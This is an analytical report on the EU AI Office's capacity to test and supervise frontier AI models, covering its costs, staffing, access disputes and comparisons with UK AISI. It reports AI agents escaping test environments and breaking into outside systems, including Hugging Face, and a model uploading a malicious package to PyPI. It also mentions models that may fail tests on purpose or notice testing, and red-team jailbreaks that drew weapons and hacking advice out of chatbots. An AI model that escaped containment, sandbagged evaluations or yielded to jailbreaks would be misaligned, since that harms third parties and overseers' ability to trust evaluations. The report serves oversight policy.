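Without a fixed set of tasks, testers can collect alarming examples, but they can't measure how often a model succeeds or compare it with another. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) says that a test worth running should reflect real conditions, measure something relevant to the risk, and meet scientific standards of measurement. The test should also be sensitive enough to show whether one model is better than another, which it can't do if every model passes or every model fails. Researchers from the Office and the Joint Research Centre wrote the paper with outside experts, all in a personal capacity.

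For example, they compare three public tests of whether a model could find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval is cheap and gives the model a lot of help, including the sections of code that contain planted flaws. A model that fails with this help is unlikely to manage a real attack, but success is only weak evidence that it could. BountyBench better matches the conditions security experts work in, but testers have to set up several systems to run it. CyberGym covers the most flaws, which makes its results more statistically reliable, but it appears to be the most expensive of the three.

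Mougan and colleagues suggest that a regulator might require the cheap test first and the others only if there are signs of higher risk. Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025) recommended something similar in a Joint Research Centre study. This would save a small office a lot of work only if a failed test means that the model lacks the ability, and a model that recognises a test might fail on purpose.

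The Office will be able to use private tests from SecureBio and the Office's other contractors. The Joint Research Centre (2025) has published a set of outside studies on how to assess models' capabilities, reach and risks. The EU's research programme has invited bids for projects on new evaluation methods, partly to support the Office's evaluations, according to Ideal-ist's listing of the call, *HORIZON-CL4-2025-04-DIGITAL-EMERGING-04*. The Commission does not appear to have announced that any test set is ready for use.

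Even a good test set may not stay useful for long. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose the 68 problems in Epoch AI's benchmark because they were difficult, significant and still unsolved in August 2026. By 29 October, mathematicians and AI systems had solved 17 of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of those solutions came from OpenAI, which released more than 700 proofs at once. No single model has solved 17 in Epoch AI's official runs. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the first five models tested, solved two.

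Tests become less useful over time because models improve and because published answers can end up in later models' training data. Keeping tests private doesn't stop models from improving, so the Office's contractors will probably have to replace some of their tests before their contracts end.

### Software that lets a model act

Testers can't tell from single questions whether a model could carry out a cyberattack, because an attack takes many steps. They have to connect the model to software that lets it use tools, see the results and try again. A capable model can look harmless if this software is poor.

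In Epoch AI's benchmark, the model can run commands, edit files, keep notes, check how much time and money it has left, and hand parts of the problem to other AI agents. It works inside a container, a sealed-off computing environment, with no internet connection but with a library of 476,000 mathematics papers. A second container checks its proofs, so the model can't tamper with the checker.

Testers need environments isolated from the internet as much as they need testing tools. Clubic reports that four of Anthropic's models reached the open internet during badly configured tests, and that Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software library. A regulator that caused a similar incident would find it hard to penalise a company for the same mistake.

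The European Commission included this software, and a method for running complex tests with it, in its tender for outside help. It is unclear whether the Office has received anything yet. The software shouldn't be a serious obstacle, because Epoch AI has published all its code. Epoch AI built its agent with Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework that UK AISI created. But someone at the Office still has to adapt the software to each new model and test, and make sure the containers are sealed.

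### Computing power for closed and open models

The Office would need little hardware of its own to test a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra, because the model runs on the provider's servers and the tester's machines only run the tools and record the results. The main computing cost would be the fee for using the model.

The Office can download open-weight models without the provider's permission, as anyone can, but it would have to run them on its own or rented machines. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte of memory, which requires at least eight high-end AI chips with 141 gigabytes each. Testers would also want to retrain the model a little to see how easily someone could remove its safeguards, and retraining can take several times as much memory. Without this hardware, the Office could test an open model only through a company that hosts it, and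 might never learn how well the safeguards withstand tampering.

Examining a model's internal activity also takes more computing power than asking it questions, because testers have to record that activity over many answers and then analyse it. With a closed model, the Commission could ask to do this on the provider's servers.

Eight chips fit in a single server, so a Commission department could easily afford a basic set-up for testing open models. Bigger experiments might need one of the EU's public supercomputers. EuroHPC JU, the partnership that runs them, offers free computing time through calls for applications. But users generally have to acknowledge the computers in their publications, help with public events and submit a report afterwards. Those conditions suit university researchers better than a regulator running a confidential investigation. The Commission may be able to get computing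 time another way, but there is no public record of an allocation to the AI Office.

*Compute for Good*, a policy report from the Office's early days, recommended giving the Office its own computing fund, partly for evaluating frontier systems. The Commission doesn't appear to have created one, and its public descriptions of the Office's work with the Joint Research Centre don't mention any shared hardware for testing models. However, the July 2026 call for contract staff includes specialists in AI chips and the infrastructure for running models.

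### What a year of testing might cost

Epoch AI's benchmark gives a rough idea of what it costs to test closed models. It tests mathematics rather than safety, but like many safety tests, it has an agent work for hours on hard tasks. Under the published limits, each model gets one attempt at each problem, costing up to $300 at the provider's standard prices. The maximum for 68 problems is $20,400, and the actual cost was roughly $20,000 per run.

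The figures below assume that the Office has a test set of this size and price for each of the five risks in its tender, runs each test three times, and tests six models a year. Euro figures use a rate of €0.845 to the dollar, as in the earlier salary comparison.

| Testing programme | Calculation | Dollars | Euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test set, one run, one model | 68 × $300 | 20,400 | 17,000 |
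| Five risk areas | × 5 | 102,000 | 86,000 |
| Three runs of each test | × 3 | 306,000 | 259,000 |
| Six models a year | × 6 | 1,836,000 | 1.55 million |

Evaluators repeat tests because a model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Epoch AI made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, most of them with larger budgets, and the model solved three more problems. It solved one of them, problem 548, in one attempt out of three. If a model has a one-in-three chance of completing a dangerous task, a single attempt will miss that ability two times out of three, and three attempts will still miss it about 30 percent of the time. The five solutions cost over $220,000 across all attempts, about 11 times as much as the benchmark run.

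Using the models would cost €1.55 million a year, about half the value of all the Office's outside contracts, which are worth about €3 million a year. Those contracts also have to pay for experts, workshops and the tests themselves, which can't leave much for using models. The lots for testing software and sociotechnical risks share €2.28 million, or about €760,000 a year. Even if all of that were spent on using models, it would cover only about half the cost.

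A more thorough programme, with ten models and five runs of each test, would cost about €4.3 million a year, more than all the contract money. If the Office instead tested six models, starting with tests at a tenth of the price and running full tests in only two of the five risk areas, the cost of the six-model programme would fall by half, to about €780,000.

These are only order-of-magnitude estimates. Multiple-choice tests cost far less than $300 a question, while a long simulated cyberattack could cost more. It is also unclear who would pay. The regulation requires providers to give access without technical or other constraints that "materially impede" an appropriate evaluation, but doesn't specify whether usage is free. If the Commission made providers pay for formal evaluations, the Office would have to pay only for its routine tests. Otherwise the Office would have to pay the €1.55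 million, which is as much as 15 contract agents cost in a year. The Commission could afford that but would have to plan for it.

### Human experts and secure premises

A model's test score is hard to interpret without a human comparison. If a model completes a simulated attack on a company network, the Commission needs to know whether an expert would take 20 minutes or 20 hours, and whether a novice could do it at all. The Office can order uplift studies, which compare people working with and without the model. But each study requires finding and paying suitable participants, and more computing power doesn't speed it up. The Commission doesn't appear to have published any human comparison of its own.

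Secure premises matter most if the Office takes a copy of a closed model's weights. Anyone who stole the weights could run the model indefinitely and strip out its safeguards. Test results need protection too, since they could include a working method for getting weapons advice out of a model, which would be useful to criminals. If the Office couldn't keep such material safe, a provider would have a strong argument for refusing to hand it over, and outside specialists might not want to share their tests.

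The regulation requires the Commission to assess an outside expert's information security before appointing them, and allows it to end the appointment if the expert fails to protect a provider's secrets. Companies submit files digitally, with a secure electronic signature. When the Commission opens a case file to a provider's outside lawyers and experts, it can restrict some documents to its own premises. But the regulation doesn't describe where Commission staff would store a model's weights or run tests on them.

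The European Commission is looking for specialists in securing model weights and in confidential computing, which protects data even while a computer is processing it. Until it hires them, it would be safer to leave the weights with the provider and inspect the model there. The Commission could require the provider to switch off its logging during the tests.

### Staff to interpret the results

When a model fails to complete a test task, someone has to read the records of what it did, decide whether the failure was real or the test was badly run and, in a legal case, explain that decision to lawyers. Without that check, the Office could wrongly conclude that the model is safe.

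The Office has employed people who understand these problems. Nine of the 22 researchers behind the proportionality paper worked there, and the paper grew out of a workshop the Office held in April 2025, according to the European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026). At least one of the nine has since left. People who know how to judge a test may not have run many under pressure, and the Commission doesn't publish how much practice the current staff have had.

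The Office is also working out how to judge tests run by others. In July 2026 it showed experts from 19 organisations a proposed system for scoring outside evaluators' skills and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, reports positive feedback on the proposal and some concerns. A good scoring system would let the Office rely on more of the testing that providers commission and save its own tests for cases where it doubts the results.

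### How UK AISI tests models

UK AISI shows how fast a public body can work once it has the staff and access it needs. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article published in The Star, reports that in April 2026 the institute was the only government organisation outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing, and that it released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

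During the reporter's visit, four specialists tried to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. They asked in various ways, and the chatbot refused. Then they used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions and prompts until it gave them a list of materials and step-by-step instructions. The same red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest version of ChatGPT. UK AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and it tells the companies what it finds so they can fix it.

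The institute also measures what models can do on their own. In spring 2026 it tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI on a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours. The models could complete it much faster. A test like this needs almost everything on the Office's list, including a realistic network to attack and a human completion time for comparison. Other researchers at the institute study whether models notice that they are being tested and change their behaviour.

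The government funds all this with £360 million, or about €400 million at the same exchange rate. That is nearly nine times the €46.5 million that has circulated as the AI Office's budget, though the two figures may not cover the same number of years. The Star puts the institute's staff at roughly 100, which probably counts only technical staff, since the institute had about 250 people in total by August 2025.

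The AI Office could demand information about how companies train their top models, which UK AISI's researchers do not receive. UK AISI keeps much of its research private, so the Office can't simply copy its tests.

The red team's work would probably be the easiest part for the Office to reproduce. Attacking the safeguards of a model already on sale doesn't require its weights, a supercomputer or a special version of the model. A few skilled people with ordinary paid access could start at once, and if they succeeded, they would have direct evidence that the safeguards are weaker than the provider claims.

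## How the Office coped with its first cases

By early December 2026 the AI Office had sent formal questions to more than 30 companies, but there was no public sign that it had tested a frontier model itself. It wrote to providers within weeks of getting its powers, but the EU took much longer to get hold of a model and to find out what had gone wrong inside the companies. A shortage of staff explains only part of the delay.

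### Five months to get access to Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company limited access to it to about 40 organisations under Project Glasswing. None of them was from the EU, according to ECO's *Meses depois do lançamento, Anthropic disponibiliza Mythos à União Europeia* (2026), a Portuguese news report. UK AISI had access and published its findings six days after the announcement.

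The Commission started by asking Anthropic for information. In April its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it had received some, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Briefs EU Regulators on Mythos Cybersecurity Concerns*. He added that Anthropic had committed to the Code of Practice and so had to assess and reduce risks even from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe". However, *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, questioned whether the EU had any authority over Mythos at that point, since the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market.

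By mid-May the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic and still had no access to its model. Accounts differ on how hard it had tried. In The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, Regnier says the Commission had sought access for weeks. But iTnews' *EU says OpenAI offers to open access to cyber security model* reports that the meetings had not yet touched on access. When a journalist asked Regnier whether the Commission had requested it, he avoided the question. The Commission may have pressed informally without making a formal request, which it would have had no power to enforce.

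OpenAI had offered access to its own cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, without being pushed, but the Commission had not decided who would use it. Regnier named ENISA, the AI Office and DG CONNECT as candidates, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. He gave no specifics on how they would keep the access secure, though a spokesman might well withhold those. The Commission seems to have been unprepared for access even when a company volunteered it, and a lack of legal powers can't explain that.

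By late May the Commission still did not have Mythos, although Regnier said in a Bloomberg report carried by the Miami Herald that it had "extensive information" about the model's risks. Anthropic then agreed to let ENISA join Project Glasswing, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June, but the offer did not include the AI Office.

Against this background, Piotr Müller asked in a parliamentary question whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. According to Agence Europe, Virkkunen cited the staff numbers and ENISA's support for DG CONNECT, and said that from August providers would have to give access "where necessary". She did not mention any tests the Office had run.

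ENISA's access took another three months. Anthropic and the EU argued over the type and scope of access, and the White House restricted foreign access to Mythos for a time, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, though not the latest version, Mythos 5.1. ENISA already had OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber and had also received GPT-6 Astra, Newman (2026) reported in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*.

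Five months against six days is an embarrassing comparison, but more staff would not have made Anthropic give the Office access any sooner. The Next Web reported in July that the Office's contracted evaluators had also struggled to get access to some frontier models. The British advantage was a good relationship with the developers, but it proved fragile. Anthropic did not give UK AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before its release either, and a British government source quoted by ECO feared that this was a sign of things to come.

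The Commission's new powers should make it less dependent on goodwill. In May Regnier had promised that once they began, the Commission would "ensure to receive, if needed" access to Mythos, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. When access came, 39 days after the powers did, he credited "constructive engagement". The powers may have helped in the background. But an EU official admitted in October that the same problem could arise again, as AFP reported in The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*

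It is also unclear how much ENISA's tests help the AI Office. The Office probably can't learn much from a cybersecurity agency's tests about whether Mythos could help someone make a biological weapon. Neither body has said publicly whether the Office sees the results.

### The first requests for information

The Commission sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, about three weeks after its powers began. The date comes from Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*; his firm represents providers of general-purpose models. Mondaq's date of 29 August can't be right, because a Commission spokesman had already confirmed the requests by 26 August, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). Virkkunen posted about the requests on LinkedIn on the weekend of 29 August, according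 to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026), which probably caused the mistake.

The first of two sets of questions went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, independent outside evaluation, and how companies monitor a model once it is on the market. The security questions included whether developers run their models in environments that the models can't break out of, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

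According to Mondaq, the second set went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the Office. They had to supply the summary and explain how they comply with EU copyright law.

Several news reports, including The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), put the total for all the requests at about 30. The Commission has not said how many companies got the safety questions. Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients in October and also said that several Chinese companies had received binding requests, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

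Three weeks is quick for a new regulator in August. The Office had a head start because it had held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with providers since 2025. The European Commission calls these talks a "first tool of choice", so it would have known which companies had stayed away. Anyone could check whether a company had published a training summary. The copyright letters are therefore decent evidence that the Office is organised but weak evidence of its technical skill.

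The safety questions are a better test, because whoever wrote them had to know what a good answer would look like. Mätzler says the requests were less simple than their heading, "Simple request for information", suggested. He also confirms that providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

Reading the answers takes more people than sending the questions. The compliance unit had 34 staff in July, according to Soares, so if each of the 30-odd companies sent a full reply on copyright, there would be about one reply per staff member. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that on 9 November, eleven weeks after the letters went out, Virkkunen said the companies had replied to the safety questions and the Office was still analysing their replies. The deadline for replies isn't public, so the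 Office may have had the documents for two weeks or two months.

The replies are not public either. In October Regnier said the rules had already forced providers to hand over information, but he declined to give details. Only the Commission and the companies know whether the safety unit noticed any weak or evasive answers, which would be the best evidence of its ability.

### Questions about the July incidents

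In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into the systems of three organisations during tests. When the news broke, the Commission's powers were still days from taking effect. Brando Benifei, the Parliament's lead on AI, complained to The Next Web that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". Soares reported that the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, described Europe's response as "silence".

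Virkkunen later said that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported their incidents to the AI Office, as the AI Act requires. She did not say whether the reports arrived before the public announcements. On 1 September Regnier said only that the Commission was in "close contact" with both companies.

The August requests dealt with containment in general terms, and the Office turned to the incidents themselves in the autumn. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had by then handed over documents voluntarily, but that the Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. Constantin repeated the story three days later but had not been able to verify it.

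The date of the detailed questions is uncertain. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon on 9 November that they had gone out the previous Friday, 6 November. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who say the Commission contacted the companies about the incidents in October, so there may have been two rounds. Virkkunen's date is more reliable for the questions she described, because she gave it on the record three days later. By her account, the Office sent these questions about the best-known incidents in its field just over three months after its powers began.

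The Office asked basic questions about how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe. Virkkunen admitted to ECO that the Office had no overall picture and had sometimes learned of cases from the press. She partly blamed the companies, which she said don't always know what their own agents are doing.

That admission is the most revealing public evidence so far about the Office's capacity. A bigger safety unit might have sent the questions sooner and reviewed incident reports faster, but it still couldn't have seen what was happening on OpenAI's test servers unless OpenAI recorded it and handed over the records.

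The wait may also have had a legal cause. Lawyers doubted whether the Act covers models that companies are still testing, and four MEPs, including Benifei, argued that it does not. Regnier disagreed, telling AFP that the Commission can act "starting from the testing phase" if a provider suffers a loss of control that affects the EU's internal market. On his reading, the Commission's power to act depends partly on whether an incident affected Europe, which would explain why the Office asked. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission could also treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. Choosing between these arguments is legal work, so hiring more model testers would not speed it up.

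The Office had few means of checking the companies' accounts itself. In mid-September the Commission was still building secure environments for testing the most advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), a German report based on Heise. Even with a finished environment, the Office could not replay the attack on Hugging Face without OpenAI's test set-up and logs. It can demand these under Article 91, but the Commission has not said whether it did.

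More cases arrived while the Office was working on the first ones. On 18 September Google said that a Gemini model had accessed three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). The scientific panel held its special meeting on loss of control three weeks later. By November Virkkunen was also talking about incidents at other companies, but she named only OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of the detailed questions.

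### No known model evaluation by December

The Commission does not appear to have begun a formal evaluation of any model under Article 92. The strongest evidence is that one of its spokespeople told Bloomberg in early December that, on OpenAI and Anthropic, it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Taken literally, this rules out a formal evaluation of either company's models over the incidents, but not informal tests of models that anyone can pay to use or an unannounced evaluation of another company's model.

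According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission was planning to open formal proceedings against both companies in December, or in January if the decision was delayed. Those would be the first such proceedings known to the public. The Office would have to assemble a case file, give the companies access to it and answer their lawyers, all with roughly the staff it had in the summer.

The Commission had fined nobody by December, which is very weak evidence of how well the Office was coping. Even a well-staffed regulator would have struggled to take a contested case through all the formal steps in four months. The absence of fines also does not show that the providers were complying, because the Office was still reading their answers.

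A delay could also come from higher up in the Commission. Soares reported that Donald Trump warned in July that the EU would pay "a very big price" after it announced a €890 million fine for Google under another law, and Bloomberg expects the planned proceedings to risk more tension with Washington. Outsiders cannot tell whether a case is waiting for the Office's analysts or for a commissioner's approval.

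## Outside judgements of whether the capacity is enough

Every outsider who has proposed a number of supervisory staff for the AI Office has asked for more than it has now or expects to have by the end of 2027. The targets range from about 150 to more than 200, while the Regulation and Compliance and AI Safety units had 72 people in July 2026. Few of these outsiders have shown how they calculated their targets, and several have signed or repeated each other's demands, so the targets are not all independent judgements.

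### Who has asked for how many people

Axel Voss, a German MEP who helped to negotiate the AI Act, wanted over 200 people in the two supervisory units by the end of 2025. In *Getting serious about AI rules*, Voss (2024) compared them with the team enforcing the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, which Virkkunen had promised would grow to 200 by the same date. He wanted the same ambition for AI, and pointed out that the British institute already had over 150 staff and no law to implement. His article argues that the Office needs experts on every systemic risk, on the market and on the law, but it doesn't estimate how many people each area would need.

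The same article gives two staff counts that are still attributed to Voss, 85 people in the whole Office and 30 on the AI Act, but it cites no source for them. Voss also wrote that in December 2023 the Commission had promised 80 additional staff for the Act, and that it then appeared to spread its recruits across the Office, including teams that do other work. In July 2026 the two supervisory units together still had fewer than 80 people.

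Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch MEP, have also reportedly called for 100 people in the safety unit and 200 in the full team implementing the Act. Both chaired working groups that drafted the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, so they know in detail what the Office has to check. Their call was circulating by March 2026, but only second-hand, with no deadline and no reasoning for the two very round numbers.

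Christoph reported in May 2026 that Pour Demain, a think tank with roots in Switzerland, judged the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate. It recommended a lower and later target of at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Christoph does not give the calculation behind the number. The target is the narrowest of the three in scope because it leaves out work on the rest of the AI Act.

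Dagens PS wrote in August 2026 that the work would probably take over 150 people. It attributes its estimate of about 35 current staff to an AI researcher called Théophile Touzet. This is almost certainly Chloé Touzet, the policy lead at SaferAI, who gave Soares the same figure a few days earlier. It is unclear whether the 150 also came from her, and it could be Pour Demain's 160, rounded down.

Five MEPs from different political groups, including Voss and Benifei, told the Commission on 18 May 2026 that the Office's resources did not seem to be growing in line with its tasks, according to The Next Web. As far as is known, they did not name a staffing figure.

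### The July 2026 open letter

Two months later, researchers and civil society groups, including SaferAI, wrote to Virkkunen and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, asking the Commission to make full use of its powers over models with systemic risk. Bengio, several MEPs and the computer scientist Stuart Russell signed, according to CERNAI, a University of Pavia research centre whose director also signed.

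The letter seems to have been mainly about whether the Commission would dare to act. In the passages Soares quotes, its signatories wrote that the regime's credibility depends on using penalties when appropriate. Touzet told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years, and that the groups wanted their message on record before the first decisions. She treated the small staff as a reason to choose targets carefully rather than to wait.

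According to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a short Czech article, eight think tanks and dozens of experts used the letter to ask for 160 staff by 2030. No other account of the letter mentions this request, and both the number and the year come from Pour Demain's report. The letter may have cited that report, or the article may have confused the two, but either way the figure is not a second estimate.

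### The targets on a common basis

The targets cover different groups of staff, so each needs its own starting point. The table assumes that the Commission fills all of the roughly 40 posts it plans for 2027, that nobody leaves, and that every recruit joins one of the two supervisory units. These assumptions favour the Office. A Commission official told Soares in July that the compliance unit had 34 people and the safety unit had 38. The table starts from these figures, which total one more than the news agency count of 71 from the same month, and allocates half of the recruits to the safety unit.

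| Target | Who counts | Deadline | July 2026 | With 40 more | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voss | Both supervisory units | End of 2025 | 72 | 112 | About 90 |
| Bengio and Schaake | Full implementation team, taken here as both units | None known | 72 | 112 | About 90 |
| Bengio and Schaake | AI Safety unit | None known | 38 | About 60 | About 40 |
| Pour Demain | Staff supervising general-purpose models | 2030 | 38 to 72 | At most 112 | At least 48 |
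| Dagens PS | Staff on the most capable models | None | About 35 | At most 75 | At least 75 |

Pour Demain gives current staffing as a range because the Commission has not published how many people in the compliance unit work on general-purpose models. If half the unit does, about 55 people now do the work for which the think tank wants 160.

Pour Demain's target is also the only one the Office could plausibly meet on time. Growing from 112 people at the end of 2027 to 160 in 2030 would mean adding 16 a year, and the whole Office grew by about 20 between autumn 2025 and August 2026. The Commission would have to fund the growth from the next long-term budget and assign nearly all the new staff to model supervision.

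Voss's deadline was unrealistic. By his own count, the Commission would have had to go from 30 people to over 200 in a year, but the whole Office gained only about 60 in the 20 months after his article. His staffing target is easier to defend, since the Commission had promised the DSA team as many people.

### What UK AISI's size shows

Critics of the AI Office most often compare it with UK AISI, which had about 250 staff in August 2025. AISI does not appear to have published a newer total, but it describes itself as "scaling quickly".

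Its budget is public, unlike the AI Office's. DSIT (2025), the institute's government department at the time, allocated it £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years. According to a footnote, this pays for the institute's current operations, so until recently the government was planning for a slight cut and no expansion. After the summer's incidents, the government announced an additional £120 million on 24 October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, and the chancellor confirmed the sum in his budget a few days later.

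Four years at £60 million a year comes to £240 million, and the new money brings the total to £360 million. The New York Times reported the same total for the institute, so its figure most likely covers several years. If the government spreads the new money evenly over the four years, the institute will have about £90 million a year.

The AI Office's supervisory units cost far less. At the Commission's rates for contract agents and officials, 72 people cost between €7 million and €14 million a year, and the outside contracts add about €3 million.

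| | UK AISI | The AI Office's two supervisory units |
|---|---|---|
| Total staff | About 250 (August 2025) | 72 (July 2026) |
| Technical staff | Over 100 (2026) | At least 21 in the safety unit (June 2026) |
| Yearly cost | £60–66 million (€68–75 million), before the new £120 million | Roughly €10–17 million, estimated |
| Can demand access to a model | No | Yes |
| Can order a recall or a fine | No | The Commission can |

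On these figures, the UK's AI Security Institute spends at least four times as much. The real gap may be wider, because the institute also has priority access to public computing programmes worth over £1.5 billion. The comparison shows that a European government can gather 100 technical specialists on frontier AI within about three years if it pays them well enough and recruits from almost any country. In the institute's August 2026 job notice, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, most offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000.

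UK AISI is a research organisation, and many of its staff do work that the AI Office can leave to others, so its size doesn't show that the Office needs 250 people. They look for new ways to make models safer and easier to control, study how AI could change people's views, and hand out more than £15 million in grants. None of them has to prepare a case file that will hold up in court. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute drew the opposite conclusion. He told Transformer that he found it hard to understand why the Office was "much less ambitious" when a body with no enforcement role could have so many people working on advanced models.

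Size does not guarantee results either. In May 2026 the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds told the House of Commons that UK AISI's tests before release had not stopped Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, from producing over 3 million sexualised images. She asked whether Britain should rethink its voluntary approach, according to a transcript from Westminster Brief. The minister replied that a number of those cases were already illegal. The episode is a decent argument for legal powers, since the institute could not have ordered xAI to do anything. But UK AISI concentrates on security risks and may not have been looking for this problem, so the episode is weak evidence about the quality of its tests.

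British support is also less secure than the budget suggests. The government abolished DSIT in July 2026 and moved its work to a larger department. Computer Weekly reported that Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warned that such a merger takes 12 months to settle, long enough for about three generations of frontier models. He asked for assurances that the institute would keep its momentum.

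The American equivalent gets just $10 million a year, or about €8.5 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion piece from September 2026. The AI Office's supervisory units look reasonably well funded by comparison. Britain's level of funding is the exception, so critics who compare the Office only with UK AISI are holding it to the highest standard in the world. That may still be the right standard for the only body with the power to take a frontier model off the market in 27 countries.

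### The Digital Services Act team

The Commission's DSA team, which oversees online platforms, is in some ways a fairer comparison because it belongs to the same department and recruits under the same staff rules. Voss reported in 2024 a promise that the team would have 200 people, but the Commission does not appear to have confirmed that it reached that size. If it did, the staff rules alone don't explain why the AI Office is small.

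The DSA team also had money from a yearly fee that the largest platforms pay the Commission under the DSA towards the cost of supervising them. Model providers pay no such fee under the AI Act, so each new post in the AI Office competes with other EU spending.

The team's early record suggests what a better-staffed regulator can do in its first year. The largest platforms' duties began in August 2023, and within months the Commission opened formal proceedings against X. Christoph recounts that it then opened cases against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta, although none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. He argues that platforms took the law more seriously once they saw the Commission asking questions and publishing preliminary findings. This is plausible, but he gives no example of a platform that changed its behaviour for this reason.

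By this measure the AI Office is not far behind. It sent its first formal requests within a month, and by early December the Commission was reportedly preparing proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic. But the Office has a harder job in one respect. Christoph notes that the DSA team could draw on years of experience enforcing EU competition law. Investigators can also see much of what goes wrong on a platform, such as illegal posts or misleading buttons, by using it. A model's dangerous ability may stay hidden until someone with the right skills looks for it, and the Commission has far fewer such people to transfer from other teams.

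### The developers' own safety staff

The leading developers do not appear to publish regular counts of their safety staff, so nobody can say by how much those staff outnumber the AI Office's. Even a published count would be hard to interpret, because an engineer who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests might be counted as a safety researcher or as a member of the product team. Much of the safety staff's work, including building filters and watching for misuse by customers, is also work that a regulator should check but has no reason to duplicate.

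The developers' advantage lies more in knowledge. Their staff know how the model was trained, which tests it failed and which warnings colleagues raised. Ten more evaluators in Brussels would not have that knowledge unless the company shared it. During an investigation the Commission can interview a company's employees, and it has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, as McNeil (2026) notes in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*. Both allow a small office to learn what a large company's staff know at little expense.

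A company with many safety staff may still not understand its own systems. According to Virkkunen, the developers she questioned about the summer's incidents did not always know what their agents were doing.

### The case for a small regulator

Some people think the Office can stay much smaller than the companies because of how the AI Act divides the work. The provider has to test its model and reduce the risks at its own expense, then prove on request that it has complied, as Mondaq explains. So the Office does not have to discover every danger itself. It can check the provider's evidence for gaps and tell the provider to fill them.

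Matthieu Delescluse, the head of the safety unit, made a similar argument at an event in London in early 2026. According to tportal, he said that the Commission had ways to make companies use state-of-the-art methods to evaluate their models, and that his unit was already talking to most providers of the most advanced models. If the Office can require a company to run a better test, it does not have to pay to run one itself.

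There are also few companies to watch. If the safety unit followed ten developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI), its 38 people would allow just under four for each. If it concentrated on the five with the most capable models, as Touzet's advice implies, it would have seven or eight for each, including the lawyers and assistants. That is enough to know a company's documents well, but not to test its models in four or five areas of risk at once.

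The number of companies may not stay small. AISI found that recent open-weight models matched the cyber abilities of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. As the gap narrows, more developers will have models that deserve a close look. Some will be small or based far from Europe, with little EU revenue to lose. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the Commission can't practically recall it.

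The Commission's remaining leverage is its power to impose fines. Christoph estimates that a fine of 3 percent of worldwide turnover would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The Commission can fine a company without proving that its model is dangerous, because refusing to hand over information or give access to a model is itself an infringement. Lawyers can build such a case without model evaluators. Christoph puts the maximum fine for these refusals at 1 percent of turnover, but Article 101 of the Act sets it at 3 percent, as tportal also reports.

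The law sets the maximum fine, but how well it deters companies depends on their chance of being caught, which the Office's staff largely determine. If Alphabet saw a one in ten chance of the maximum, its expected fine would be over €900 million, and it would have strong reason to spend heavily on compliance. At one in a thousand, the expected fine would be about €9 million, which might be less than the cost of delaying a model for a few weeks of extra tests.

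### Claims that nobody can check

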